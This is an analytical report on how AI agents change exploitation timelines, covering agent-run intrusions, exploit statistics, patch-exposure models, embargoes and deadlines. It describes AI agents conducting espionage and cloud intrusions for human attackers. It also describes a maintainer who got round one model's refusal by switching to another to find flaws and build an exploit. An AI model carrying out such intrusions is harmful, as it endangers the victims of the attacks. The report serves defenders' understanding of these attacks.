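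Several security specialists objected to the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, told CyberScoop that it lacked transparency, described techniques that existing tools could already perform and was hard for outsiders to check. A consultant quoted by The Stack complained that Anthropic had not given defenders a single technical trace of the attack to look for. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, another critic asks why the attackers got what they wanted from the models 90% of the time when ordinary users don't.

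The most serious objection to the timings is the lack of technical traces, because nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the one to four hours, and the company sells the same models for defence. The objection about familiar tools matters less, since an agent could save time by using ordinary tools without pausing, but some of the high request rate may come from ordinary scanning software. Doubts about whether models could carry out such long attacks at all look weaker now, because agents had completed AISI's 32-step range by 2026.

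### Other intrusions in 2026

Later reports give more intrusion times, but the start and end points of these times differ widely. Two come from the cloud security company Sysdig. Underhill (2026) covers the first in *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes*. The second is from an intrusion that Sysdig's *AI agent at the wheel* (2026) calls the first agent-driven one its researchers have captured. The Hacker News (2026) reports how long the intrusion's final phase took. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a theft by suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group, and Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case.

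| Reported by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underhill | Stolen passwords or keys in hand | Administrator's control of a cloud account | Under 10 minutes |
| The Hacker News | Start of the last phase | Copy of an internal database | Under 2 minutes |
| Anthropic | One stolen developer token | Full control of a cloud environment | About 3 hours |
| Unit 42 | Breach of a public-facing service | Use of the victim's own cloud AI | Under 10 hours |

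The two-minute figure covers only the end of an attack that had already passed through several systems. The first and third start with stolen access, so they leave out the time the attackers spent obtaining it. In the ShinyHunters cases, one member looked for such access by downloading 1.8 million Android apps to search for passwords and keys.

In the ransomware case, Unit 42 estimates that several professional teams would normally need around two weeks to do what the attacker did in under ten hours. The attacker was about 34 times as fast if that means 14 full days, or eight times as fast if it means ten eight-hour working days. Unit 42 doesn't specify which it means or how it arrived at the estimate. A person set the objectives and made the important decisions, so the ten-hour figure is for a human attacker using agents, not for agents alone.

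Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in its newer cases, with people choosing the targets and reviewing what the agents had stolen. In one, the attacker collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. In another, the attacker found one method that worked and repeated it against roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Like those for the PaperCut launch, these figures mostly reflect how many targets an attacker can handle at once.

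### How the cases came to light

Attack logs record things that laboratory tests leave out, such as targets the attacker didn't prepare, defences that work and people who stop for the night. On the afternoon of 1 September, a web firewall blocked the PaperCut attacker at one target. Minutes later the campaign hit a bug, which the agents fixed before carrying on. A test designer is unlikely to have planned for either event, or for the 161 attacks that reached the last step and produced nothing.

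But there are only a few such logs, and most exist because of a mistake. The PaperCut attacker left a directory open. In the campaign that Unit 42 traced to a Chinese-speaking attacker, the agent exposed the attacker's files by starting a file server in the wrong folder. Anthropic can see attacks only if they use its models. Attackers who run a model on their own computers and protect their files may never appear in these records. It isn't clear whether they would be slower because they take more care or faster because they are more skilled.

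Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are its most notable ones, not typical misuse. Security companies have reason to lead with their most alarming figures, such as 26 seconds or seven minutes, which are usually the fastest times in the log.

The logs are also less exact than they look. Some of GreyNoise's timestamps are precise to the second, but others, including those for the first domain administrator and the mass launch, fall exactly on the hour or half-hour. An error of a few minutes would matter for a five-minute takeover, though not for a four-day wait.

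None of these cases has a human control group. The closest comparison is PaperCut's record of another intruder who used the same flaws. That intruder took about 28 minutes from the first command to the last one listed, pausing for up to ten minutes between commands, whereas the AI campaign was collecting passwords within a minute of its launch. The pauses look like a person thinking or doing something else, but PaperCut doesn't say whether the intruder was human. The intruder was also installing remote-access software, a different task from the AI campaign's.

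## Industry statistics on how soon vulnerabilities are exploited

For 2025, Google's security researchers put the average time-to-exploit at minus seven days, while the security company Flashpoint put it at 44 days. A third company, VulnCheck, found a median of 120 days. The figures differ because the companies counted different flaws and measured from different events. All three measures have fallen, but most of the fall in Google's series came before AI agents could write exploits.

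### Where the figures come from

The best-known series, from Mandiant and Google's other threat researchers, tracks the average time from a patch's release to exploitation. For 2018–19 the average was 63 days. It dropped to 44 days for 2020–21, then to 32 days for 2021–22 and only five for 2023. It turned negative in 2024, at minus one day, and the estimate for 2025 is minus seven. A negative average means that exploitation typically came before the patch. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an analysis from the investment firm a16z, gives the whole series but describes it as the time from disclosure to attack, whereas Google Cloud counts from the patch.

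The 44-day figure for 2025 comes from Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends*. VulnCheck's best-known figure is the share of exploited flaws that attackers had exploited on or before the day the CVE record was published. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that share as 28.96% of the 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. The 120-day median for the same year comes from VulnCheck's next report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026).

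Microsoft reports the shortest time to exploitation, a median of under 24 hours, according to *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026). The figure comes from Microsoft's latest *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026. The security company Rapid7 reports a median of five days, according to *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (CSO Online, 2026). Rapid7 measures the time until the US cybersecurity agency CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

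| Source | Flaws counted | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | Patch | First known exploitation | Mean of −7 days (estimate) |
| Flashpoint | Exploited flaws in its own database | Disclosure | First observed exploitation | Mean of 44 days |
| Garrity | Flaws first seen exploited in 2025 | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median of 120 days |
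| CSO Online, on Rapid7 | Flaws that CISA listed | Publication | Listing by CISA | Median of 5 days |
| Blake, on Microsoft | Not specified | Discovery | Weaponization | Median under 24 hours |

Microsoft's figure is probably closer to exploit development time than to time-to-exploit. Weaponization usually means having a usable exploit, which an attacker may not have used yet, and someone may discover a flaw months before the public hears of it. A median of a few hours would fit the laboratory results for agents. An earlier edition of the Microsoft report gave an average of 14 days, according to Security Affairs, but measured it from the flaw's announcement, so the two figures don't show a fall from 14 days to one.

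The choice of end point can greatly change the result, even within one company's data. In an older analysis, Flashpoint measured the time from disclosure to the publication of an exploit and found averages of three to six days for 2017 to 2021, with no overall trend towards faster exploits. The average for 2020 was 6.47 days, compared with 745 days in Flashpoint's newer series, which ends at the first observed attack.

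### How one set of flaws can give minus seven and 44

Take ten invented flaws whose makers published a fix on the day of disclosure. Attackers exploited three of them before disclosure and seven afterwards. The times from disclosure to first exploitation, in days, are

−240, −120, −18, 1, 4, 9, 20, 44, 80, 150

The sum is −70, so the mean is −7 days. The median is 6.5 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 4 and 9.

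| What the analyst reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all ten | −7 days |
| Median of all ten | 6.5 days |
| Mean of the seven exploited after disclosure | 44 days |
| Median of those seven | 20 days |
| Share exploited on or before disclosure | 30% |

The mean is negative even though attackers exploited most of the flaws after disclosure, because two long-running secret attacks outweigh the rest. The mean also depends heavily on how far back investigators can trace those attacks. If the logs for the first flaw went back only 40 days, the mean would rise from −7 to 13 days, but the median would stay at 6.5.

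The real figures also describe different sets of flaws. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 flaws (70%) in Mandiant's analysis of 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. In Flashpoint's data, by contrast, N-days made up over 80% of the exploited flaws tracked over four years. Flashpoint doesn't specify whether its average counts zero-days as negative values, counts them as zero or leaves them out. VulnCheck's median is long partly because it includes old flaws when someone first sees an attack on them. Only 47.7% of its 884 flaws had CVE numbers from 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026).

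The time-to-exploit can also depend on whether it is counted from the patch or from disclosure. Ezra and Zhang describe two flaws in the web programming language PHP that leaked in October 2026. Attack attempts reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch and four days before disclosure, so the time-to-exploit is minus half a day if counted from the patch and minus four days if counted from disclosure.

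### Missing data for recent years

Any series that groups flaws by year of disclosure will show shorter times-to-exploit for recent years, even if attackers haven't become faster, because the recent flaws that will take longest to exploit haven't been exploited yet. For example, a flaw that became public in December 2025 could not have had a 745-day time-to-exploit by the end of that month.

Flashpoint doesn't say how it groups flaws, but its averages look much like what this bias would produce. The table's third column gives the time from the middle of each year to the end of 2025, which is roughly how long the average flaw disclosed that year had been public by then.

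| Year | Flashpoint's average (days) | Time available (days) | Average as a share of time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 745 | 2,009 | 37% |
| 2021 | 518 | 1,644 | 32% |
| 2022 | 405 | 1,279 | 32% |
| 2023 | 296 | 914 | 32% |
| 2024 | 115 | 548 | 21% |
| 2025 | 44 | 183 | 24% |

Flashpoint's average time to exploitation fell by 94%, from 745 to 44 days, but as a share of the time available it fell by only about a third. Missing data could explain most of the drop if Flashpoint groups vulnerabilities by the year they were disclosed, but not if it groups them by the year they were first attacked.

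Mandiant's series may have a similar problem. Its 2023 analysis covered flaws disclosed that year, but the analysis of 2018–19 by Metrick and colleagues also included older flaws. Two of these had CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 but no observed attack until 2019. Together, those two waits would add nearly 100 days to an average over the study's 60 flaws, which is more than the 63-day average for the period. Mandiant therefore either excluded such cases or had long zero-day attacks to offset them.

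Counting only attacks within a fixed period after publication avoids this bias. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to the 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The count for 2026 will probably rise, because the most recent flaws hadn't yet had their full 31 days and evidence of exploitation often surfaces late.

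Grouping flaws by the year of the first attack also has a problem, because the median then depends partly on how many new flaws are published. VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45% from the previous half-year. With many more new flaws, the average exploited flaw will be younger, even if the chance that a flaw of any given age is exploited stays the same.

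### Sensors, dates and flaws that nobody exploits

Metrick and colleagues considered their estimates conservative because they used the first attack with a reported date. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some reports give only the month or quarter. It also suggests that companies have become better at spotting zero-days, which could make 2023 look worse than earlier years even if attackers' behaviour had not changed.

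The sensors change from year to year as well. VulnCheck added evidence from its own decoy systems in October 2025 and greatly expanded another source that year. Its decoys detected 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue. A new sensor can lengthen the average time to exploitation by adding old flaws that attackers have been using for years, or shorten it by detecting attacks in their first hours.

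Publication dates are another weak point because a CVE record can appear long after disclosure. jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) gives the example of an email server flaw that became public in 1983 but has a CVE number from 1999. Delays of a few days matter more for recent statistics. If an attack comes 10 days after disclosure and the CVE record appears on day 15, the attack will look as if it came five days before the flaw was public. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a further delay. According to Tenable, flaws take an average of 15 days to appear there.

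The same post criticises Zero Day Clock, a website that shows time-to-exploit falling from 2.3 years to 1.6 days over eight years. One page of the site defines this measure as the time from a CVE's disclosure to confirmed exploitation, while another defines it as the time from public disclosure to an available exploit. The site also counts 320 zero-days for 2024, while Flashpoint's database has 89. The post's author works on that database and has an interest in the comparison, but the site's two definitions are clearly incompatible.

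All of these averages leave out flaws with no known exploitation. Garrity's newly exploited flaws for early 2026 equalled only 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. Flashpoint's 44 days therefore applies only to the minority of flaws with a recorded attack. Faster attackers could even raise the averages. If agents made it worthwhile to exploit a neglected flaw from 2021, any average that groups flaws by year of first exploitation would include a value of about 1,800 days.

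### Common errors in press reports

AlgeriaTech credits Mandiant with finding that attackers exploit 28.3% of CVEs within 24 hours of disclosure. That can't be true of all CVEs, because only 1–3% of them are known to have been exploited. The figure resembles VulnCheck's, which is a share of exploited flaws only. Mandiant's figure of minus seven days is a mean, although CISO Community's *The striking collapse of the handoff window* (2026) calls it a median. Flashpoint's 745-day figure is for 2020, although TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* gives the year as 2018. Mandiant's 44-day average for 2020–21 is easy to confuse with Flashpoint's 44-day average for 2025.

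Another common mistake is to treat the statistics as covering only zero-days. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* applies the five-day average to zero-days, although it covers N-days too. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) mentions only attacks before disclosure, but VulnCheck's 28.96% also includes attacks on the day of publication, and Garrity notes that not all of those involved zero-days.

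### How much of the fall is due to AI

AI probably caused very little of the fall up to 2024. Mandiant's average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days (83%) of that drop had occurred by 2023. The experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited known flaws from their descriptions came in 2024, and agents that can write browser exploits followed in 2026. Ezra and Zhang, who argue that AI has removed the main obstacle to attacks, concede that attackers were already getting ahead of patches before agents existed.

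Mandiant's data does not prove the claim in the title of Analytics Drift's *AI Made Cyberattacks Faster Than Patches. Mandiant's Data Proves It*. Google Cloud says it does not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes attackers using AI mainly to research targets, deceive people and develop malware. Some of these uses may have saved time, but neither publication attributes the negative average to them.

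An increase in zero-day attacks explains much of the earlier fall. Zero-days made up 58% of the flaws in Mandiant's 2018–19 analysis, 61–62% in the following years and 70% in 2023. Most of the flaws that attackers used most often in 2023 began as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022, according to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024). The trend seems to have continued in early 2025, when exploited zero-days appeared at a 46% higher rate than in 2024, while exploited flaws overall rose by 23% (Robinson, *Time to next exploit*, 2025). Robinson suggests that attackers may be targeting zero-days more or that developers may be missing more flaws.

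Attackers don't seem to have become much faster at exploiting newly patched flaws between 2018–19 and 2023. Metrick and colleagues report that 42% of their 60 flaws from 2018–19 were N-days. Attackers exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the patch and another 15% within a month, so they exploited 29% of the N-days within a week and 64% within a month. CPO Magazine gives 29% and 56% for 2023. With about 25 N-days in the first study and 41 in the second, the difference at one month could easily be chance. Slow exploitation changed more clearly, with at least a quarter of the exploited flaws taking more than six months in earlier years, compared with only two N-days in 2023.

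Fast attacks on patched flaws also predate capable AI. Metrick and colleagues list nine flaws from 2018–19 that attackers seem to have exploited within two days after someone published exploit code or a proof of concept. Flashpoint still considers such public code, combined with search engines that find vulnerable servers, a major reason for fast attacks.

### The case for AI since 2025

The argument that AI is speeding up exploitation is much stronger for 2026. Ezra and Zhang cite a 2017 RAND study of more than 200 zero-days, in which professionals needed a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. Agents have since built some exploits in hours. If the work of writing exploits used to hold attackers back, they should now be able to exploit more flaws sooner. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, wrote after the PHP attacks that AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch or advisory into a working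 exploit. Microsoft says AI is "compressing attack timelines".

*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits. This is some evidence that AI is being used to turn patches into exploits outside the laboratory. But the tool's existence doesn't establish how quickly it works or how many attacks it has enabled, and Google found it after the period that the published statistics cover.

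VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 are mixed. The median fell by a third, but the share of flaws exploited on or before CVE publication also fell, from about 29% to 23.43%, and the number exploited within 31 days barely changed. Garrity concludes that claims about AI's impact go beyond the evidence so far, partly because attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help (1.3%), about the same rate as for other flaws. However, that rate is weak evidence about AI writing exploits for flaws that people have found. The data also ends in June, before the PaperCut attack and before Epoch AI showed that a freely available model could build complete Firefox attacks.

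AI can also distort statistics that measure the time until exploit code appears. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 2025 vulnerabilities, 16.5% more than the previous year. Much of that growth was associated with AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. A fake exploit published an hour after an advisory would shorten the measured time without helping any attacker.

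### How to tell the causes apart

A fall in the average doesn't show what caused it. In the invented set of ten flaws, the mean would drop from −7 to −22.4 days if agents halved all seven waits after disclosure. It would drop by the same amount if agents had no effect but the 44-day flaw had instead been a zero-day that attackers had used for 110 days before disclosure. The mean for the N-days alone would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 22 days in the first and still 44 in the second.

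Useful evidence would therefore track N-days separately, with the same sensors each year and the same follow-up period for every flaw. It would also account for how hard each flaw is to exploit. Help Net Security describes a simple login flaw in a WordPress payment plugin that attackers exploited soon after an exploit appeared in 2023. A memory flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software took them much longer, despite immediate attention and public exploits, because the software had several layers of protection. If agents are now doing the difficult work, that gap should shrink, and attacks should also speed up on flaws without published exploit code. If public code and scanning are the main causes of faster exploitation, attacks on flaws without published code should be no faster than before.

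Even careful time-to-exploit statistics would miss some of AI's effect, because they track only the first attack on each flaw and not later campaigns like the one against PaperCut servers. To measure those, researchers would need to record when each later group of attackers began using a flaw and how quickly the number of victims grew. They could then use files recovered from the attackers' servers to identify which groups had used AI to write the exploit.

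## How faster exploits affect the time defenders have to patch

Most organisations take weeks to install a patch, so when an exploit appears within hours, almost every vulnerable machine is still open to attack. In a simple model based on recent patching data, bringing the exploit forward from day 30 to the first six hours adds 24 days of exposure per machine. Even faster exploits would add very little exposure, because almost all of it would then come from slow patching.

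### How long patching takes

The 2026 data breach report from the US telecoms company Verizon gives a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that CISA lists as exploited, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 for others.

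Products that update themselves are much faster to patch. Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between a Firefox fix appearing in public source code and its release. They also describe Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that rolls out updates in stages to a company's devices.

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | The organisation detects the flaw | The flaw is fully patched | Median of 43 days |
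| Moody's | Public disclosure | The flaw is patched | Median of 87 days (exploited flaws) |
| Firefox | The fix is in public source code | Mozilla releases it | Median of 19 days |
| Windows Autopatch | Rollout | 90% of enrolled devices have received the patch | Typically 7 days |

A company that detected a flaw 44 days after disclosure and patched it 43 days later would match both Verizon's and Moody's medians, so both figures could be right for the same company. The data also covers different periods. Verizon's runs from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), while Moody's used data from February 2026 on flaws disclosed over the previous two years.

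The Firefox and Autopatch figures both stop before the restart that completes the update, which Autopatch forces only on day 11.

Verizon's median of 43 days must either leave out unfinished fixes or count individual machines. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws, so the median for all listed flaws at all organisations can't be 43 days. Abbasi (2026) writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that the security company Qualys contributed more than a billion patching records, which would make sense if each record described one flaw on one machine.

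### What an earlier exploit adds

Suppose that every machine has the flaw when the patch comes out, and that the unpatched share then halves every 43 days. After t days, the unpatched share is

u(t) = 2^(−t/43)

An exploit that appears on day 30 finds 62% of the machines unpatched. One that appears after six hours finds more than 99%.

Exposure is the time a machine remains unpatched once an exploit exists. In this model, a machine that is still unpatched will stay that way for another 62 days on average (43 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), no matter how long it has already gone unpatched. If an exploit appears on day 30, 62% of machines are still unpatched, so the average exposure across all machines is 62% of 62 days, or 38 days. If it appears after six hours, the average is almost the full 62 days.

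| Median patch time | Exposure if the exploit appears on day 30 | Exposure if it appears after six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| 21.5 days | 12 days | 31 days |
| 43 days | 38 days | 62 days |
| 87 days | 99 days | 125 days |

Halving the median patch time from 43 to 21.5 days cuts the exposure to a fast exploit from 62 days to 31. With the 43-day median, the exposure was 38 days when exploits took a month, so halving the patch time more than offsets the effect of faster exploits.

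Exposure rises by the largest proportion for organisations that patch quickly. An organisation with a median patching time of seven days used to have nearly all of its machines patched by day 30, and its exposure now rises about twentyfold. For one with an 87-day median, exposure rises by only about a quarter. This supports the warning by Xiao and colleagues that even organisations on a "responsible" patching schedule are now much easier targets, although fast patchers still have far less exposure than slow ones.

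Attackers would gain little from even faster exploits, because cutting the six hours to 36 minutes would add only about five hours of exposure per machine. Whether an agent needs one hour or twelve matters a lot to a company that tries to patch on the same day, but very little to one that takes weeks.

### What the model leaves out

Exposure measures the opportunity for an attack, and the biggest factor it leaves out is whether anyone attacks. Most flaws have no known exploitation. When an attack does happen, it may not involve an unpatched flaw. In Verizon's 2026 data, exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in for the first time, but they accounted for only 31% of breaches.

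The average also doesn't show that an attacker may need only one unpatched machine, such as a forgotten server. After 200 days, 4% of machines in the model are still unpatched. If a company has 100 machines and patches each one independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one is still vulnerable. In practice, companies tend to patch similar machines together, which lowers that chance.

Real patching doesn't follow such a smooth curve either. In the model, 89% of machines are still unpatched after a week, while with Autopatch, typically only 10% are still waiting to receive the patch. Some machines never get a patch because the maker no longer supports their software. Organisations may also patch faster when they hear of attacks, which would make the real exposure shorter than in the model.

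### Embargoes and the 90-day norm

Defenders can also gain time before a flaw becomes public. Under an embargo, the people who know about the flaw agree to keep it secret while the software's maker prepares a fix. Researchers commonly give the maker up to 90 days, a norm that Google's Project Zero popularised. The OCaml security team, which handles flaws in software written in the OCaml programming language, also describes 90 days as its usual embargo.

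The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an argument against this norm by Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. Anand says the norm assumes that the finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw, and that anyone else who finds it will also take their time. It also assumes that the maker has a head start on the fix and that attackers will need days or weeks to turn the patch into an exploit.

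Anand reported a flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, he downloaded the code changes from security patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, and built a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. He says experienced specialists used to need days for such work, but nobody timed one on the same patches. Anand is a former finalist in a leading hacking contest, so the 30 minutes shows how long a skilled person took with a model.

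If several people are likely to find a flaw, a long embargo leaves users exposed without a patch. But a shorter one helps only if the maker can finish a sound fix in time. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Others who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. The source code fix was already public, because Linux developers commonly correct such flaws in the open and keep only their significance secret. That approach is much riskier when an agent can read every change and look for the ones that fix security flaws.

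### When a rumour is enough

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes a flaw in cohttp, a web library for OCaml that he helps maintain. The flaw could let a visitor reach files outside the folder that a web server was meant to share. After receiving a private report, he asked an agent to look for problems with file paths in the affected code. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent then took under a minute to build an exploit against a test server on his own computer.

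Within about ten minutes of Madhavapeddy posting a fix for public review, his website received requests that tested for this kind of flaw. Review normally takes a few days, and a release follows within a week or two. Attackers could therefore see the fix well before users could install the new version.

The "rumour" was a very good hint, though. Madhavapeddy knew which library to search and what kind of mistake to look for. The minute it took to build the exploit doesn't seem to include the search. In the 2024 experiment, the GPT-4 agent's success rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw in 15, when it wasn't given descriptions of the flaws. Current agents are much stronger, but a vague rumour about a large program would still leave them a lot of code to search.

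The probes are also weaker evidence than their timing suggests. Automated scanners have sent similar requests to websites for many years, so the timing of some probes may be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy says the probes matched the exact pattern of the flaw, but he doesn't report a successful break-in.

### The PHP flaws

The embargo on two flaws in PHP, the language behind most websites, failed in October 2026. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a web server. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers found them in August and planned to publish them with a patch on 21 October.

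| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October | A user of the Hacker News forum leaks details |
| 21 October, about 02:00 GMT | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, about 14:00 GMT | The patch and the official disclosure come out |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |
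| 28 October, 05:14 GMT | GreyNoise first records a successful attack on its sensors |

The earliest attempt came four days before the patch and the disclosure. The 12-hour lead over the patch that Ezra and Zhang describe applies only to the second wave. According to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, Amazon doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws. They may have leaked, or the attacker may have found them independently, and nothing in Amazon's account shows that the attacker used AI. AI's clearest role was on the defenders' side, where an OpenAI-funded audit used a model to show that the flaws were exploitable.

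After the announcement, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours. The count was in the millions by the time its chief executive posted these figures that evening. Yet Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that as of the next day, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. The security company Defiant had also found no confirmed break-in across more than five million websites.

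GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first successful attempt to about six and a half days after the CVE record appeared. By then, the company had recorded more than 200,000 attempts, though only some of its sensors ran vulnerable software. The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network linked to the US government.

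The huge number of early attempts therefore made the time to patch look shorter than it was for most victims. An organisation that patched within six days would have done so before the first successful attempt on GreyNoise's sensors, but possibly not before attackers compromised the firewalls. In the 43-day model, about 90% of machines would still have been unpatched after six days.

### Faster releases

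Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. A fix finished at a random moment waits about 15 days on average for a monthly release and three and a half days for a weekly one. The shorter wait matters because one of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits was ready within about an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before users could get the patched version.

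Google also delivers small updates directly to Chrome users. Madhavapeddy points out that maintainers of a programming library can't do the same, because they don't control the computers their code runs on. A new release of cohttp protects a website only after its owner rebuilds and restarts the software that uses it.

A maker could instead hide a fix until its release, but the fix would then get less outside review. Madhavapeddy posted his publicly to get that review. He also argues that a fix takes more work than an exploit because it must not break anything else. A maintainer can't ship a patch that fails on most machines, whereas an attacker can discard an exploit that does.

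### Shorter deadlines

CISA (2026) issued the strictest new official rules, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, on 10 June. The directive sets patching deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. According to Tenable, the deadlines depend on how exposed the system is, whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how severe the technical impact would be. If a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether intruders have already got in, CyberScoop reports. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026.

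The directive also lets agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day rule, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox. Without that option, a three-day deadline would probably be unrealistic for organisations that now take 43 days.

If an agency patched its machines evenly over three days, their average exposure to an exploit that appeared after six hours would be about 1.3 days, compared with 62 days in the original model. But exposure also depends heavily on when the three days start. For the PHP flaws, three days from CISA's listing would have ended on 29 October, a day after the first successful attack on GreyNoise's sensors.

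Amazon wants organisations to measure patching deadlines in hours. In a guest article for VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale proposes putting a patch on a small group of internet-facing machines within four hours of someone declaring the flaw critical. He cites two programming tools, Langflow and Marimo, which attackers targeted 20 hours and under 10 hours after their advisories, respectively, so a three-day deadline would have been too late for both.

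Organisations can meet such deadlines only if they can tell which flaws are urgent. Kale recommends combining CISA's list with severity scores and predictions of exploitation. In the study he cites, this cut urgent work by about 95% but missed 14.4% of exploited flaws.

AI agents may also make existing ratings of how likely a flaw is to be exploited less reliable. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic study. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, and it used at least one flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely" to take full control of the machine.

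### Mitigation before patching

A mitigation makes an attack harder without removing the flaw, for example by disabling the vulnerable feature, blocking suspicious requests, or taking a server off the public internet. In *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Coker (2026) reports that Dick O'Brien, an analyst at the security company Symantec, argues for this approach. O'Brien wants companies to track how quickly they mitigate a flaw rather than how quickly they patch it. He also recommends measures that don't require knowing about the flaw, such as allowing only approved programs to run and limiting what each account can do.

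O'Brien supports his case with a Zero Day Clock forecast that the average time from disclosure to exploitation will fall to one minute in 2027. The forecast is weak evidence because the site's definitions conflict, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose a company with a median patch time of 43 days applies a mitigation after one day, and the mitigation stops nine attacks in ten. If each later day before the patch counts as a tenth of a day of exposure, total exposure falls from 62 days to about seven, a bigger improvement than halving the patch time.

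The nine-in-ten figure may not last, because an agent can study why an attack failed and try another route. PHP's developers say that updating is the only complete fix for their two flaws. Some mitigations also disrupt service. Before the PHP patch came out, French public bodies, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline, and banks in Japan also went offline. This stopped the attack completely but also shut out customers.

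### Code with fewer dangerous flaws

Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of dangerous flaws by moving critical software to memory-safe languages such as Rust. These languages prevent many of the mistakes that let an attacker read or overwrite a program's memory. Software makers can also add protections that make memory flaws harder to exploit. Protections like these seem to have stopped most of Codex's exploits in tests by Wijayadi and colleagues.

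These measures would help with the browser and kernel flaws in the Anthropic study, and GreyNoise's labels suggest that at least one of the PHP flaws also involved memory. The measures wouldn't have fixed the flaw that let Anand pay nothing at an online shop. Cohttp also had a flaw even though it's written in OCaml, a memory-safe language.

Both are logic flaws, in which software breaks its intended rules without necessarily crashing. The usual automatic tools rarely detect them, but Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that language models can find them, and that the simplest methods worked best. As memory flaws become rarer, attackers may turn to logic flaws, which can take much less work to exploit once found.

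### The case against rushing

A patch can do more damage than the attack it is meant to prevent. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had released the update without a staged rollout, which might have limited the damage to a small group of machines.

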